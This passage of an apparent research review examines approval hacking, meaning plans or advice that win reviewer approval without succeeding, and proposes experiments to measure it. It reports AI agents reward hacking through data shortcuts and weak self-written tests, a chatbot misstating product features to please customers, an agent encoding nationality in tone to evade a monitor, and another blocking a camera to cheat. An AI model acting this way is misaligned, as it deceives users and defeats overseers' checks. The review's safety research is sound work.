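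Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because they would know the answer the second time. A good plan might therefore look bad only because weaker participants happened to get it. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, which educational testers use to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the people who answer it. They treated each combination of a question and a plan as one test item. In simplified form, the model is:

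probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the participant's skill, β is the difficulty of the item, and γ is how sharply the item separates skilled participants from less skilled ones. Suppose γ is 1, participants with a skill of 1 get plan A, participants with a skill of 0 get plan B, and both groups succeed half the time. The estimated difficulty is then 1 for plan A and 0 for plan B, so B is the more helpful plan even though the raw success rates are equal. A second equation uses the time participants took to answer correctly, since a helpful plan should also save time.

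The table shows how often various predictors picked the more helpful plan of a pair. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Predictor | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Preference of most participants | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o judging the plans | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Success of a GPT-4o agent using the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |

No predictor was correct more than 63% of the time. The reward models agreed with participants' preferences in 53–67% of pairs, as expected, since developers mostly train such models on preferences. But they correctly predicted which plan would help the GPT-4o agent only 35–43% of the time, so choosing the plan that a reward model rated lower would have helped that agent more often.

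The percentages probably somewhat understate the reviewers' accuracy. Each plan was executed only about seven times, so the plan that looks more helpful in the data is often the wrong one. If one plan has a true success rate of 85% and the other 75%, seven attempts with each will put the better one ahead only about two times in three. Even a perfect judge would seem wrong in about a third of such pairs, although the timing data reduce the problem. There were also only about 150 pairs of each kind, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 8 points.

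Another comparison in the same study avoids the first of these problems because it doesn't depend on deciding which plan was better. The interface assigned plans regardless of participants' choices, so some got the plan they had preferred and others got the one they had rejected. The two groups rarely differed in accuracy or speed, so participants' choices were in effect hardly better than random ones.

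Balepur and colleagues tried to predict which plans participants and models preferred from surface features: the number and length of a plan's steps, its readability, the variety of its vocabulary and the words it shared with the question. These features explained 12–14% of the variation in participants' preferences and 37–58% in models' preferences, but at most about 5% of the variation in helpfulness. Participants favoured short plans with short steps, and for trivia they also favoured plans that repeated words from the question. Shorter plans did help with trivia, but not with mathematics.

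One question asked how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each game. One plan was to calculate totals for all 15 games and divide at the end. The other was to divide the points by 15 first and then work with the numbers for a single game. Both lead to the right answer, three. Most participants preferred the first plan, perhaps because it resembled what they had learned at school, but only 30% of those who used it answered correctly, compared with everyone who used the second. The first plan involves larger numbers and more multiplication, which may be why people made mistakes.

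Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts to carry out the 25 least helpful plans, some by people and some by the GPT-4o agent. Most failed because the person or agent carried out a correct step badly. A reviewer who only checks that every step is correct would therefore approve many plans that fail.

Planorama shows that reviewers judged plans poorly, but it doesn't show approval hacking, because nobody had selected or trained the plans for approval. The reviewers' errors correspond to the gap that Zhou measured before training in the experiment with mathematics answers. A generator trained on these reviewers' preferences would probably learn to exploit the errors by writing shorter plans that echo the question, with little effect on success.

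The same interface could test this prediction. For each question, an experimenter could add the plan that a reward model rates highest out of 64, then assign all the plans at random as before. The added plans would show approval hacking if participants preferred them more often than the other plans but weren't helped more by them. The original user study cost $4,000, so this experiment would be cheap.

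### Plausible plans for everyday errands

Judging whether a single plan will work is easier than choosing the better of two similar plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people to make this easier judgment about plans for six everyday errands, such as exchanging currency or booking a flight. GPT-3.5, which is very weak by current standards, wrote each plan and carried it out through simulated services, so no real money moved. The researchers rated three of the plans as correct and three as flawed.

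He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. One could edit the plan, one could correct each action as the software carried it out, one could do both, and one could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the correct outcome. The table gives the results for the 63 people in the group that could do neither.

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan (out of 5) | Participants who trusted it | Correct outcomes |
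|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flight booking | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of participants trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones, so trust was almost unrelated to plan quality. Across all six tasks, 87% trusted the plan and 54% of the outcomes were correct, an approval-outcome gap of about 0.33. As in Planorama, the gap measures ordinary reviewer error, since nobody had optimised the plans for trust.

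The researchers' own ratings didn't reliably predict the outcomes either. The credit card plan, which they considered flawed, usually worked, while the trip plan, which they considered correct, almost always failed. For the trip, the software tended to select an itinerary that didn't match the request. The currency plan failed because it put two transactions into one step, and the software turned each step into exactly one action, so the second transaction never happened. The tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but a reader who forgot it would have seen nothing wrong with the plan. Over the whole study, the software failed in 235 of 717 runs that began with a top-rated plan, nearly always because it entered a wrong detail or didn't produce a usable action.

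Letting people edit the plans had limited benefit. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Success on the currency task rose from zero to only 10–13%, because few people noticed the overloaded step and split it. Editing also damaged good plans. On the alarm task, the groups that could edit succeeded 75–82% of the time, compared with 89–95% for the groups that couldn't. Correcting actions during execution was more useful on the trip task, raising success from 3–6% to 22–23%. Over all six tasks, the four groups did about equally well.

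If reviewers can edit a plan, a bad outcome may be their fault rather than the generator's, so later experiments should run both the original and the edited version. A yes-or-no question about trust also leaves little room for approval to rise when 87% of people already say yes, because even a generator that fools everyone can gain only 13 percentage points. Asking reviewers to rank several plans avoids this limit.

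Users in a more recent study also seemed to accept most of what they were shown. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a version of an Excel assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that asks questions and presents a plan before it edits the spreadsheet. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly in the panel, although 14 said they liked being able to. Participants preferred the assistant with plans to one without, but their finished spreadsheets had much the same features either way. The tasks, such as making a household budget or choosing a film, had no correct answer, so we can't tell from the study whether the approved plans were good.

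### Defects in finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that people miss many defects even in finished work, which is easier to check than a plan because it can be tested. They had 36 participants each supervise a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it had a visible defect, which made the supplied checks fail, and in the last two it had a silent defect, which violated a stated requirement but did not make the checks fail. Participants could read, edit and run the code, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

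People readily noticed faulty code when the checks failed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In the other 43 cases they handed over faulty code, usually without suspecting it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those cases (79%).

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones, but often that check couldn't have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants obtained evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases and recognised the defect in 30 of them.

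Someone reviewing a plan for the same billing program couldn't run that test, but could ask how the program will treat refunds. A plan is also much shorter than the code it leads to, so it is unclear whether a plan reviewer or a code reviewer would miss more. The researchers planted this study's defects themselves, so, like Planorama, it does not test approval hacking.

In the study, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so an experiment with only a few tasks could reach very different conclusions depending on which tasks it used. The share also rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw their results on the first three tasks, though practice may account for part of the improvement. An experimenter who wants to compare plans from before and after training should keep the outcomes secret until the reviewers have finished, because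 reviewers who see them may become stricter partway through.

### Running the rejected coding plans

Software is probably the best domain for the full design. Kumar and colleagues note that Claude Code, Cursor and other coding tools already have a mode in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything. Tests can score the result. A model can carry out the plans, and an experimenter can freeze that model, just as they can freeze a model reviewer, and give it the same time and compute for every plan.

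The experimenter would start with programming tasks that have hidden tests. A generator would write sixteen plans for each task, and the reviewer would score all of them. The frozen executor would then carry out both approved and rejected plans several times each, starting every run from a clean copy of the code. To see the effect of training, the experimenter would repeat this with plans from a generator trained on the reviewer's approval. These plans would be mixed with the old ones so that the reviewer can't tell them apart.

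No published study appears to have done all of this, but *CodeTaste* (2026) does part of it. It presents a benchmark for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. In one setting, a model writes five plans, a model judge picks one, and an agent carries it out. With GPT-5.2, the average score was 25.5%, compared with 16.4% when the model wrote a single plan. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chosen plan did worse than the single plan.

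The Sonnet result could mean that the judge chose badly or that the five plans were worse than the single plan to begin with. Running the four rejected plans would have shown which, but the benchmark has results only for the single plan and the judge's original choice. The researchers therefore added the single plan to the five and showed the judge all six in random order. Sonnet's estimated score recovered, and they concluded that the five plans were probably weaker. That conclusion is reasonable, but the test doesn't show whether the judge chose better than chance among the five. The gain with GPT-5.2 could likewise come from better plans rather than good judgement.

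The data are missing because of how people normally use plan review. *SWE-Manager* (2026), for example, describes a system that chooses among written proposals for software changes before anyone has written code, so that only the chosen proposal has to be implemented. Such a system is meant to save the work of implementing the other proposals, but an experimenter has to do that work.

### How many runs are enough

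Suppose plans picked at random succeed 50% of the time and the reviewer's choices succeed 60% of the time. An experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level. The standard formula, in which 1.96 and 0.84 come from those two requirements, gives the number of runs in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

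A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 388, so each arm needs about 390 independent runs. Halving the difference to 5 percentage points roughly quadruples that number, to about 1,560.

Repeated runs of the same plan aren't independent. Running one plan 390 times would measure that plan very accurately but show almost nothing about how the reviewer's other choices perform. If half of all plans succeed 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the results of two runs of the same plan have a correlation of 0.3² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36. An experimenter who runs each plan m times then needs 1 + (m − 1) × 0.36 times as many runs in total as one who runs each plan once.

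| Runs of each plan | Plans needed per arm | Total runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 390 |
| 5 | 190 | 950 |
| 20 | 153 | 3,060 |

Running each plan several times reduces the number of plans needed, but never below about 140 in this example. Ten plans run 39 times each give 390 runs, but only as much information as 27 independent runs. It is usually most efficient to take about 390 different tasks and run one approved plan and one randomly picked plan for each, for a total of 780 runs. Comparing plans for the same task also removes differences in difficulty between tasks, so fewer runs may be enough.

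Repeated runs help distinguish a bad plan from an unlucky one. Suppose a plan has a 70% chance of success. With a single run, the chance of wrongly judging it a failure is 30%. If the experimenter runs it five times and calls it a failure only when most of the runs fail, that chance falls to 16%. The false approval rate then includes fewer good plans that failed by chance.

Sandboxed tasks can also be repeated, which helps separate good planning from luck. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested different kinds of plans on household tasks in a text-based simulated home. With the model DeepSeek V4, the best of three kinds solved 84% of the tasks, and at least one of the three kinds solved 90%. Retrying the best kind three times solved 96%. The six points that a good reviewer could apparently gain by choosing the right kind of plan for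 each task may therefore come from having more attempts.

### When the executor decides the result

All these calculations assume that the executor follows the plan. Oota and colleagues checked this by giving plans to a general-purpose agent as part of its instructions. On three of their four benchmarks, the agent carried out the plan's steps in order in only 12–45% of runs, depending on the benchmark and the model. The measure is rough, since two people who checked a sample of household runs often disagreed. Still, in the household tasks the agent clearly followed longer plans less often, keeping to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps and 5–21% of plans with six or seven.

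The plans also made little difference to success. DeepSeek V4 solved 44% of the household tasks without a plan and 48% with one. On a set of real software problems, it solved 38% without a plan and 36% with one. An experiment with this executor would be unlikely to detect a difference between good and mediocre plans. Executors that force the model to work through a particular kind of plan did much better. One that breaks the task into subgoals and delegates them to separate workers solved 84% of the household tasks with the same model.

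The study also had a second model, Gemma 4, rate the plans for the household tasks from 0 to 3, and the ratings had a correlation of at most 0.18 with success. This is weak evidence that Gemma 4 is a poor reviewer. The ratings were mostly high, with averages between 2.4 and 2.8 for nearly all the combinations of model and kind of plan, so there was little variation that could match the outcomes. Each correlation also compared plans for different tasks instead of several plans for the same one, and the executor added failures of its own. The low correlation could come from a reviewer that can't recognise a good plan, or from a competent reviewer and an executor that ignores the plan it is given.

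A plan can also suit one executor and not another. *From Plan to Action* (2026) examines how closely coding agents follow the plans in their instructions. The agents solved fewer problems when the researchers removed the standard plan, and also did worse when the researchers added phases that followed good engineering practice but didn't fit the model's usual way of working. A reviewer who values thoroughness would probably approve the longer plan, and this might be the right decision if a human engineer were carrying it out. In Planorama, the plan that was more helpful to people was also more helpful to the GPT-4o agent in only 57% of the mathematics pairs and 63% of the trivia pairs.

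The agent that carries out a plan can hide approval hacking or make it appear where there is none. A very capable agent may notice that an approved plan is bad and do something better without reporting it, so the plan appears to have worked. A weak agent may fail to carry out an ambitious but sound plan, so the reviewer appears to have been fooled into approving a bad one.

The experimenter can detect the first problem by including some runs with no plan and some with a deliberately broken plan. If the broken plans do as well as the others, the executor isn't using the plans, and the results can't be used to judge them. Recording how closely the executor followed each plan also helps. But the main comparison should include every run, even those in which the executor abandoned the plan. A capable agent is most likely to abandon a plan when it is bad, so leaving out those runs would remove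 many of the bad plans from the data.

Using two or more executors shows whether a result depends on a particular one. If the experiment is meant to inform a particular company, the best choice is the executor that company uses. If that executor repairs bad plans in the experiment, it will also repair them at the company, so approving them does less harm there too.

### When a success isn't genuine

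The outcome check can also fail, because an executor may pass it without doing the task. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) had seven AI agents build models that predict a number or a category from a table of data. The agents could see their score on a public test, and each task contained a shortcut that raised this score but was useless on new data.

In one task, many rows came from the same source, such as a single user, and the same sources appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up a source's average in the training data instead of learning how the other columns predict the result. The hidden test contained only new sources, which had no averages to look up. A model that had learned from the other columns would do about equally well on both tests, while one that relied on the averages would do far worse on the hidden test.

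Two model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. When the instructions included a rule against reward-hacking shortcuts, the average fell by only about 6 percentage points. In most of the runs that both judges counted as reward hacking, the agents had named the shortcut or questioned the method.

Nobody reviewed plans in this experiment, but its lesson applies to scoring plans. If an experimenter used the public score as the outcome, a poor plan that had won approval would seem to succeed whenever the executor took the shortcut, and the approval-outcome gap would look smaller than it was. The problem is worse if the plan itself proposes the shortcut, for instance by recommending "customer history" as the main predictor. A reviewer might well find this convincing, and the high public score would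 make the approval look correct. The outcome check therefore has to be hidden from the executor as well as the generator and the reviewer, and it should use fresh data.

For coding tasks, the tests that come with a program aren't a sufficient check. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) produced 500 changes to existing programs that contradict the programs' documentation but still pass every existing test. In one example, a scoring program that should accept only exact matches was changed to also accept answers with a similar meaning. For each change, they created a test that the original program passes and the altered one fails.

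An experimenter can write hidden tests for plans in the same way, starting from the written requirements of the task. It is best to write the tests before reading any of the plans, so that they don't favour one approach. They should check the finished program's behaviour rather than its implementation. Otherwise an unusual but sound plan will count as a failure, and a reviewer who approved it will seem to have been fooled.

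## What can simulated worlds and games show?

A simulation can include a product launch, which a sandbox cannot, because it replaces the customers with a model of their behaviour and runs a year of sales in seconds. The experimenter can run all sixteen launch plans, and even every plan that a generator writes during training. The experimenter can therefore train the generator on approval and track whether the true value of its plans rises too. But every result depends on how closely the simulated world resembles the real one.

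### Advice rated before and after the purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the most complete experiment of this kind, training chatbots to advise people on what to buy, where to eat and which online course to take. Each piece of advice is a very short plan that the customer judges, acts on and later sees succeed or fail.

In each conversation the customer chooses among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see a table of these facts, but the customer can't and has to ask. The customer also has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and is free to buy nothing. A fixed rule gives the true value of the decision:

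| What the customer does | Utility |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys an option that doesn't meet the requirement | −1 |
| Buys an option that meets it | Lowest price of any suitable option ÷ price paid |

If two of the televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

The customers in training were simulated too. In each comparison, the language model Llama-3.1-70B played a customer who talked to two chatbots, decided what to buy from each, and said which service they preferred. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for each setting and used them to train two small models that are now old, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

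They compared two kinds of feedback. A *foresight rating* comes right after the conversation, when the customer can only predict how the purchase will turn out. It is a form of approval. A *hindsight rating* comes after the customer sees a simulated outcome, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.

When Liang and colleagues trained models on foresight ratings, satisfaction rose steadily and utility fell. In the shopping setting, Llama-2-7B ended with a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71, so on average its customers would have done better to leave without buying anything. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so between 71% and 86% of customers must have made one. In one conversation, a chatbot trained this way told a customer that the cheapest television had 8K resolution, although the table did not specify its resolution,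 and the customer bought it.

With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility rose together, and utility ended at +0.18. The results for restaurants and courses went in the same direction.

The utility of −0.71 came from a training method that keeps generating new replies and adjusting them to a reward model. A method that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons did less damage, with a utility of −0.51. We would expect this if the first method applies more selection pressure, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

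Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. The participants shopped in ten scenarios and read replies that the chatbots had written in advance.

| | Trained on foresight ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
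| Regret rate (choosing to return the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally happy with both chatbots, so their approval wouldn't have helped anyone choose between them. But nobody in the study used the chatbot as it was before training, so the study doesn't show that training raised people's approval. The evidence for that half of approval hacking comes only from the simulated customers. The study also used only ten scenarios, although the chatbot trained on hindsight did consistently better across them.

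### How good does the simulation have to be?

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight ratings work even if the simulated outcomes contain mistakes. A chatbot can raise a foresight rating by making the customer too optimistic. It can't change a simulated outcome this way as long as the world model, which simulates the outcome, isn't given the conversation. The world model may be wrong about a television, but its error will be the same whether or not the chatbot exaggerates, so exaggerating doesn't raise the hindsight rating.

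They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with the small model they were training. Utility still reached +0.12, compared with +0.18 for the large world model and −0.71 for foresight ratings. This supports the argument, but the world model's task was easy, since it mostly had to work out whether a product met a stated requirement.

The argument covers what the chatbot says about an option but not which option it recommends. If the world model wrongly treats one brand of television as 8K, a chatbot trained on hindsight ratings will learn to recommend that brand without needing to exaggerate. This matters more for plans, because a simulator has to read a plan to carry it out. A simulator that overestimates how customers respond to discounts will favour launch plans with large discounts. If the simulator is a language model, confident wording in the plan might bias its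 predictions directly.

Hindsight about one choice can also leave the customer unaware of the alternatives. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot, trained on hindsight ratings, said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, which met the requirement, and had no reason to complain. A manager whose launch succeeds is in a similar position if a rejected plan would have achieved the same result for less money.

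Finally, some harm may appear only after the simulation stops. Liang and colleagues give a bound for this. If γ is the weight of each period relative to the one before, and the reward in any period lies between r_min and r_max, then comparing two policies after N periods can misjudge the difference between them by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Suppose each month counts 90% as much as the month before, and monthly results range from 0 to 1, so the largest possible total is 10. The comparison can then be off by up to 2.5 with N = 12 and up to 0.2 with N = 36. These bounds assume that the simulated months are accurate.

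### When outcomes are the problem

Farquhar and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their experiments, training on later outcomes caused the reward hacking, and MONA's step-by-step approval reduced it. At each step, the agent tries to maximise:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this step + expected reward for all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

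The first of their three environments is a programming task. An agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash writes test cases for a problem, then writes code and is rewarded if the code passes those tests. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent did better on the held-back tests, though its measured reward was lower.

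In the second environment, an agent rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. Its decisions changed when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

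The third is a grid on which an agent should push only one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. Using data that Farquhar and colleagues released for one version of this experiment, Heath (2026) calculated in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did.

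In a further test relevant to hindsight, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement in the loan task with a simulated outcome. A frozen copy of the decision-maker completed each case, and its result served as the approval for the rewriting step. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because this led the frozen copy to the "right" decision.

These findings are compatible with those of Liang and colleagues because a different signal was faulty in each study. In the shopping task, the customer's prediction was wrong and the outcome measure was right by construction. The MONA environments had adequate approval of each step but a faulty outcome measure, since the agent could write its own tests or block the camera. Training on outcomes therefore helps when a generator can mislead the reviewer but can't tamper with the measurement. If the model that wrote the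 launch plan also chose how to count sales, rewarding it for sales could make matters worse.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA addresses cheating that takes several steps, but not cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user. Proposing a persuasive launch plan is a single step, and by their analysis the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. MONA therefore doesn't solve approval hacking, and they don't claim it does. None of the three environments had a human overseer whom the agent could persuade, so the results don't show how MONA would perform with a manager who likes bold forecasts.

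Researchers disagree about which signal to train on. Farquhar and colleagues consider foresight safer than hindsight feedback for future systems much more capable than people, provided that other methods deal with single-step cheating. They list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. At the safe end, the overseer approves only actions that would help with the overseer's own way of finishing the task. Methods that use simulated outcomes come fourth and fifth. This disagreement is about training, so it doesn't affect an experimenter who records simulated outcomes but never rewards the generator for them.

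Heath also tried a more realistic overseer, a classifier trained on examples to tell intended behaviour from cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Training lasted at most about 3,000 steps, compared with around a million in the original. The agent had barely learned the task and probably had not had time to learn to cheat either, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence about the effect of learned approval.

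### Chess players with dishonest advisors

Games need no model of customers, because their rules define everything that can happen in them. Chess also has programs that play far better than people and can estimate how much each move improves or harms a position. So an experimenter can check a single piece of advice within seconds, without waiting for the end of the game.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving a chess player advice from an oracle, a program that is much stronger at chess but can only send messages. The oracle's goal is either to help the player win or to make the player lose, and the player knows the odds of each but not which oracle is giving the advice. A hostile oracle can't suggest obvious blunders, because the player would stop following its advice. It has to learn which bad moves look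 good to people, much as a generator trained on approval might learn which bad plans look good to managers.

One useful measurement in the proposal is the lowest probability of a friendly oracle at which the player gains by listening. A player who must ignore any oracle less than 40% likely to be friendly can make less use of risky advice than one whose threshold is 20%. Miller and colleagues also suggest having the player choose a move before hearing the advice, then allowing only that move or the oracle's. This would show exactly when the advice changed a decision.

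In 2023, a LessWrong user called Zane organised a version with human advisors and described the first game in *Deception Chess*. The player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800–900 on the US Chess Federation scale, and the three advisors were around 1500–1600, a gap at which the stronger player wins nearly every game. One advisor was honest and two wanted Alex to lose. The opponent was a computer program that Zane estimated at 1200–1300.

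Alex won, but thought it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest advisor. He concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisors, and found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. The liars also played their part badly. One of them gave good advice early on to build trust, but the computer's position collapsed before he could exploit that trust. He also made up a danger to Alex's queen to put Alex off a move, but the danger was real and the warning kept Alex from making a serious mistake.

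In a second game the player was new to chess, the advisors had ratings of about 1900 on Chess.com, and the computer's official rating was 1400. This time the player lost. The honest advisor called the decisive capture a terrible blunder, but time was running out and the player made it anyway. He had also misunderstood the notation several times and hadn't realised that two of his advisors were lying.

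Zane never organised a third game, and the first two can't show whether a larger rating gap makes deception easier. They ended in one win and one loss, and they had different players, opponents and rating gaps.

One commenter on the games argued that a beginner who mixes up the notation would lose even with honest advisors. Another replied that people who rely on AI advice for hard problems will also be confused and short of time, so the experiment should include such mistakes. Both points are reasonable, and a control group of similar players with three honest advisors would help to separate the effect of confusion from the effect of dishonest advice. If the control group also lost, confusion would be enough to explain the result.

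Another commenter suggested testing single moves instead of whole games, which would be faster and less noisy. Players also wouldn't be able to work out who is honest from how earlier advice turned out, just as the manager of a product launch can't.

Experimenters could also use single moves to test for approval hacking, which was not done in either game. For each position, they could take a bad move and have a model write sixteen arguments for it. Some players would see an argument picked at random, and others would see the one a second model rated most convincing. If players in the second group accepted the bad move more often, selecting for persuasiveness would have raised the false approval rate. Repeating the procedure with good moves would show whether the chosen arguments were simply clearer.

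Language models can now play all the roles in a simulated game, as they do in the two advice games in *The Point of No Return* (2026). In one, a guide who sees a whole maze recommends a direction to an explorer who sees only the surroundings, and any direction that isn't on a shortest path counts as deceptive. In the other, an advisor who knows the expected returns of investments recommends them to an investor who sees only public descriptions. The advisor receives no commission if the investor asks for a second opinion. The investment game has the basic elements of approval hacking, because the advisor earns money by being believed and the investor can't see whether the advice is good.

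### Business plans that play out in a simulator

Recent simulations of companies come closer to the launch example. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) had ten language models manage the call centres of 14 fictional banks. Each model read management reports and chose a plan, such as moving staff to the evening or adding an AI voice agent. The researchers ran each plan on 200 random 13-week sequences of calls, then ran the same sequences with no change, so any difference in the results came from the plan. Seven of the models chose plans worth 5–7% of the total cost of making no change.

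In a separate task, every model forecast the effects of the same list of changes before the simulation ran. The forecasts and the outcomes are on one scale, as an approval-outcome gap requires. The models usually got the direction right, but all of them overstated these three effects:

| Change | Average forecasts, by model | Effect in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance for staff | Calls 9.0–12.6 seconds shorter | 8.6 seconds shorter |
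| Offering to call customers back | Wait 1.1–5.4 seconds shorter | 0.2 seconds shorter |
| AI voice agent | Repeat contacts up 0.46–0.58 percentage points | Up 0.10 points |

The first two errors would make a plan look better than it is, and the third would make it look worse. One possible cause is that the models had access to sales material that exaggerated the benefits. But the errors are measured against a simulator based on call records from 1999 to 2003. Those calls involved no voice agents or other AI tools, so the simulator's designers had to assume how such tools affect calls. The fivefold error about repeat contacts may therefore come partly from those assumptions.

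Siddiqui and Perera also had models forecast the effects of 33 real changes in organisations, with the details disguised. Models that forecast well in the simulator also tended to forecast these real changes well, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across 12 models and a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.92. This is good evidence that the simulator can be used to rank forecasters, although part of the agreement may come from how well the models estimated their own uncertainty. The correlation doesn't show that a plan which works in the simulator would work in a real bank.

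No model explicitly recommended leaving operations unchanged, even at two banks where no available plan reliably improved on doing nothing. An experimenter should therefore add "change nothing" to the candidate plans, because otherwise a reviewer who picks the best of sixteen harmful plans will seem to have chosen well.

RehearsalBench has no reviewer. To test for approval hacking with it, researchers would need to show managers several plans for each bank, record their choices and run all the plans. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) has both a judge and a simulator, but uses them for different tasks. In one task, a model judge scores business advice for qualities such as structure and communication. In another, an agent writes a complete company strategy, including workforce size and a project schedule, and a simulator carries it out. Having the judge score the strategies as well would show whether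 its approval predicts simulated results.

Two other studies rated plans and then simulated them, but the ratings and outcomes were not independent. *The Collaboration Paradox* (2025) used a simulated panel to rate three responses to a blocked transport route, then simulated each response in full. The panel followed fixed rules, so a plan with a high transport cost received a poor cost rating. Because the simulation used the same parameters, the panel could hardly be fooled as a person might be.

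The problem is easier to miss in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026). A program generated military plans for one side and kept the one with the highest quality score. When it chose from eight plans instead of taking just one, the opponent's win rate in a simple wargame fell from 92% to 82%. But the wargame scales each side's combat power partly by that same quality score, so a high-scoring plan has an advantage whether or not it is any good. Because the outcome depends on the score used to select plans, it can't reveal approval hacking, and the lower win rate may not mean that the selected plans were better.

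### Plans that exploit the simulator

Choosing plans by their simulated results favors plans that benefit from the simulator's errors, just as choosing them by approval favors plans that benefit from the reviewer's errors. Rerunning the winning plan with fresh random events removes the optimizer's curse, but it doesn't correct errors that the simulator makes on every run.

In RehearsalBench, for example, the chance that a voice agent resolves a call doesn't depend on how long the call would have taken. A real voice agent would probably resolve more of the short, easy calls and leave the long ones to staff, so it would save less staff time than the simulated one does. A generator trained on these simulated results might learn to recommend voice agents too often. Siddiqui and Perera sensibly also test every plan under favourable and unfavourable assumptions, but all three versions share the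 same basic mechanics, so a plan that exploits those mechanics could do well in each. A second simulator built by a different team would be a stronger check.

The same weakness affects research that deliberately looks for loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes models that trained in simulated institutions and found ways to exploit the institutions' rules. A language model acted as the simulator and scored every strategy, so a high score could mean that a strategy exploits the institution, or only that the simulator scored it wrongly. The researchers therefore had to check the simulator's work against human judgements.

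Designers also decide what counts as success. In the shopping task, Liang and colleagues gave an ideal purchase a utility of +1 and an unsuitable one −1. If customers can return an unsuitable television with little trouble, −0.1 might be fairer. The average utility after training on foresight ratings would then lie between −0.07 and +0.06 instead of at −0.71, so it would no longer be clear that customers should have left without buying anything. Training on hindsight ratings would still give a higher average, at least +0.18. Recalculating the results under several reasonable definitions of success shows which conclusions depend on the designers' choice.

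### Simulated reviewers

A model that stands in for a human reviewer has to make the same mistakes as people, because approval hacking exploits mistakes. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people in ten scenarios. It preferred the same shop as most people every time, and its purchases and other actions matched people's with 95% accuracy. Ten matches out of ten are encouraging, but would occur about 6% of the time even if the true rate of agreement were only 75%.

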